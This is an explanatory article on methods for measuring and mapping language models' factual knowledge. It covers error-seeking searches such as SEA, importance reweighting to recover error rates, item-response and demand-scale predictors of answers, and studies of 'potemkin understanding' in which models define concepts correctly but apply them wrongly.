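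The BeQu paper's revised title is more cautious than the original. It refers to "stated knowledge", whereas the original referred to evaluating what models "(Actually) Know". Stated knowledge is worth measuring in its own right, because people who ask a chatbot about a person or a place see only what its answer includes.

A tester could estimate how much a model knows but leaves out by drawing a random sample of the reference facts missing from its answers and asking about each one. If GPT-5.4 answered half of them correctly, it would know roughly 63 percent of the reference facts, rather than the 26 percent it stated. The questions would have to be open rather than multiple choice to limit lucky guesses, but even an open question reveals part of the fact being tested, as when asking which prize a sculptor won in 1962 reveals that she won one.

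## Searching for errors and predicting unasked answers

Random questions give a fair estimate of how often a model is wrong, but they are a slow way to collect its errors. If a model knows 95 percent of the facts in a region, it will answer about 19 out of 20 random questions there correctly. Some researchers therefore use earlier answers to choose the next question, and others use them to predict the model's answers to questions that nobody has asked.

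### Following the errors

A model that fails on one passage of an encyclopedia will probably fail on similar passages too. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, built a search on this idea and called it stochastic error ascent, or SEA. It uses English Wikipedia, split into 28.8 million paragraphs, and works as follows:

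1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write and reword multiple-choice questions, 25 for each paragraph, and put them to the model under test.
3. Mark every paragraph on which the model gets more than half of the questions wrong.
4. Find the paragraphs most similar to the marked ones, and pick 40 of these at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

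Software measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The program also records which later paragraphs each marked paragraph led to. If those later paragraphs are easy for the model, the program stops searching near the marked one.

The researchers ran 20 rounds, or 20,000 questions, on each of eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model trained on R1's output, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model cost between $29 and $77 to test. Writing the questions cost about $30, and the rest depended mainly on how much the model reasoned before answering.

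The SEA paper compares SEA with two other automatic methods. One of them, AutoBencher, takes a topic, retrieves Wikipedia pages about it and builds a difficult test from them. With about 2,000 questions per model, the models got on average 38 percent of SEA's questions wrong and 30 percent of AutoBencher's. SEA therefore found about 27 percent more errors, and each error cost a ninth as much to find.

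The other method, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks without consulting any outside source. Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as this method for the same budget, at 1/599 of the cost per error. These figures are much less informative, because the researchers counted failed tasks for one method and marked paragraphs for the other. The two figures also can't come from the same count, since finding 40.7 times as many errors for the same money would reduce the cost per error to 1/40.7, not 1/599.

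Five students checked 1,000 of the generated questions and found the recorded answer in the source paragraph every time. Yet GPT-4o answered only 28.6 percent correctly when the researchers gave it the relevant text for 1,000 questions it had got wrong. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies on its memory more than on the text. But some questions may also have had a second defensible option, which the students' check could have missed. A search for errors will tend to collect such questions, just as a difficulty filter does.

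### Where the errors cluster

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini failed on many of the same subjects, especially in culture and the arts. Errors by Qwen2.5 and the R1-trained Llama overlapped in health, fitness and the natural sciences. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each had a separate cluster of errors, with weaknesses that included history and society.

In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers instead drew the first batch from all of Wikipedia, without regard to category. The errors were now mostly about baseball, football, swimming, railway projects, music and Russian localities. The same three models still made similar errors, now mainly about music, so the resemblance between them seems fairly robust. The list of weak subjects is less robust, because a search that begins near baseball will find more errors about baseball.

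A search can also follow the model's uncertainty instead of its errors. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs*, did this with a database of medical facts stored as triples. For each triple, their program calculates

I = −log₂ P(object | subject, relation)

where P is the probability that the model completes the fact with the recorded object. A probability of one half gives a value of 1, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10. The program moves from fact to fact through the database, favouring paths with high uncertainty and well-connected entities. It then writes training questions about what it finds. A high value doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact, since it may prefer "heart attack" where the database has "myocardial infarction".

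Neither search shows why the model fails. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* that the same failure can occur because the model lacks the knowledge, can't recall it reliably or can't apply it. They repeatedly trained a model on its weak points and retested it. In 57.1 percent of the cases where it still failed to apply a piece of knowledge, its ability to recognise or recall that knowledge had changed. Developers therefore need to ask follow-up questions like those in WikiProfile before they can decide how to fix the errors.

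### Why the yield is not an error rate

Suppose a model doesn't know 5,000 of 100,000 facts (5 percent), and a search like SEA finds 400 errors in 1,000 questions. Anyone who took the search's 40 percent yield for the model's error rate would conclude that the model doesn't know 40,000 of the facts.

The search was very good at finding errors. A random sample of 1,000 questions would have found only about 50, but it would also have put the error rate at about 5 percent, with a margin of 1.4 points. The search provides almost no information about that rate, because it could still have found 400 errors if the model lacked only 1,000 facts, all on closely related subjects.

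The tester can recover the error rate by recording each question's chance of selection. An error that had a 1 in 10 chance of being found stands for about ten errors like it, so the tester counts it ten times. In general,

estimated number of unknown facts = Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the errors found and πᵢ is the chance that the search would ask about fact i. Survey statisticians use the same method when they deliberately interview more people from a small group.

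Suppose the search in the example drew 900 of its questions from a region of 2,500 facts near earlier errors and the other 100 from the remaining facts. Within each region, every fact was equally likely to be chosen.

| Region | Facts | Questions | Chance of selection | Errors found | Estimated unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near earlier errors | 2,500 | 900 | 36% | 396 | 1,100 |
| Everywhere else | 97,500 | 100 | 0.1% | 4 | 3,900 |

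The total of 5,000 is correct, but each of the four errors in the second row stands for 975 unknown facts, so a fifth error would have raised the estimate to almost 6,000. The margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the plain random sample. A search that concentrates on errors gives a less precise overall rate than a random sample, even with the right weights.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that a test leaves out. If the search had asked no questions about the second region, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 98.6 percent, and a map would have to leave that region blank.

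After its first round, SEA can select a paragraph only if it resembles one that the model has already failed on, so most of Wikipedia cannot be selected. A tester could estimate an overall error rate from the first batch, but 40 paragraphs are very few for an encyclopedia of this size. It would be better to set aside some questions in every round, perhaps one in ten, for paragraphs drawn at random from the whole source. Each paragraph's chance of selection would still change between rounds as the search found more errors, but this would not harm the estimate as long as the program recorded the chances before each draw and none of them was zero.

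### Predicting answers to new questions

Even a well-designed search tests only a tiny share of all possible questions. To say anything about the others, a tester has to predict the answers. Exam boards have long used item-response models for similar purposes. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. With a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 percent chance on one of difficulty 3.

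Suppose twenty models have answered the same 1,000 questions. A tester can work out the difficulty of each question from their answers, put 50 of the questions to a new model to estimate its ability, and then predict its answers to the other 950. This can save a lot of money. But the method doesn't work for a question that no model has answered, because the question's difficulty is unknown.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating the questions themselves. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A separate score records how hard the answer is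 to guess.

The researchers also work out the level on each scale at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model's level is 2. To make their actual predictions, the researchers train a program on each model's past results to turn a question's ratings into a probability of success.

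They tested this on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table shows how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Averaged word meanings | Llama 8B trained on the question text |
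|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used for fitting | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings did no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new benchmarks. This is useful because a tester usually wants predictions for questions unlike those already asked. Some models were more predictable than others, with scores on new benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint of the paper, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026.

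For a map, it matters more that the predicted probabilities are right on average. If a predictor gives the model a 70 percent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, the model should get about 700 right. Here the probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but they are averages over many benchmarks, and the error on any one of them can be larger.

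### Can isolated facts be predicted?

A model's skills should be easier to predict than its knowledge of isolated facts. A model that can add most pairs of six-digit numbers can probably add the next pair too, but its knowing the birth year of one minor sculptor is little evidence of whether it knows another's.

The demand scales are too coarse for such distinctions. *Scales++* (2025), which uses them to choose small sets of test questions, lists the five kinds of knowledge as applied science, formal science, natural science, social science and customary knowledge. Two questions about the birth years of minor sculptors would probably get the same ratings on all five, so the predictor would give both the same chance of a correct answer. Knowledge also seems harder to predict, as Zhou and colleagues found that the social science scale separated successes from failures less well than any other.

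Popularity only partly predicts which questions a model will answer correctly. In *Head-to-Tail*, GPT-4's accuracy on films fell from 59.3 percent in the most popular of three groups to 10.9 percent in the least popular. Given equal numbers of questions from each group, a predictor that used only a film's group would score about 0.72 on the measure in the table above, but within any one group it would do no better than chance. If GPT-4 knew 10.9 percent of the 7.5 million least popular films, the predictor could not identify which 800,000 or so they were.

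Song and colleagues tried to predict errors from the text itself. They took passages from a longer search for GPT-4o's errors and trained two versions of BERT to recognise the ones on which GPT-4o got most questions wrong. The better version was right about 68 percent of the time. Because the passages all came from the search, many resembled one another. This may have made the task harder than it would be on a random set. But the result gives little reason to think that a passage's text reveals whether a model knows the facts in it.

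Predictions can still reduce the number of questions needed to map a model's knowledge if the tester checks some of them. Suppose a predictor gives an average chance of 40 percent that the model will answer correctly over 10,000 questions in a region. The tester asks the model 200 of these at random, and it gets 33 percent right, while the predictor's average for the same 200 was 41 percent. Subtracting the 8-point difference from the overall prediction gives an estimate of 32 percent. The better the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones within the region, the fewer questions the tester needs. For isolated facts of similar popularity, the predictor would barely reduce that number.

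### When a definition doesn't predict its use

When people test each other, they routinely predict the answers to questions they haven't asked. A student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can presumably complete a poem in one. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but then chose "soft" to fill a gap that had to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it said the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has potemkin understanding if it correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

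The researchers asked models to produce and edit examples of a concept, and also to judge whether given examples fitted it. For the judging task, they used recent competition poems for literary terms, cases written by economics doctoral students for game theory, and 40 Reddit posts for psychological biases. After defining a concept correctly, the models misjudged about 28 percent of the examples, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper reports this as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The conference version prints an overall figure of 0.44, which must be a mistake, since no model scored below 0.47.

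A definition alone may be too easy a test, so the researchers also required up to four correct judgements before they treated a model as having passed. They then counted how often a model that passed got all ten further judgements right. This share rose from 19 percent with the definition alone to 40 percent with four extra judgements. Getting all ten right is demanding, since a model with an 85 percent chance on each would manage it only 20 percent of the time if the judgements were independent.

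In two further experiments, models checked their own output. In the first, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time and o3-mini, a reasoning model, 1 percent. In the second, models that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, sometimes deliberately wrongly, and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one 31 percent of the time, and 33 percent for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model can also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But badly worded questions could also cause disagreements, so the limit isn't strict.

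The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubled scale makes the results look worse than they are. This is fair for the judging task, but the post also wrongly halves the 40 percent error rates for producing and editing examples, which the paper had not doubled. The post's stronger objection is that the study has no human comparison group. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so some would fail these tasks too. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30 percent of the time, and thinks the results are some evidence that models generalise badly.

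The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how much worse than people the models are at applying concepts they can define. But for these seven models, a correct definition was a poor predictor of correct application. A tester can check whether this inference is reliable for a current model by asking it to define and apply each concept in a random sample, then counting how often the two results agree.
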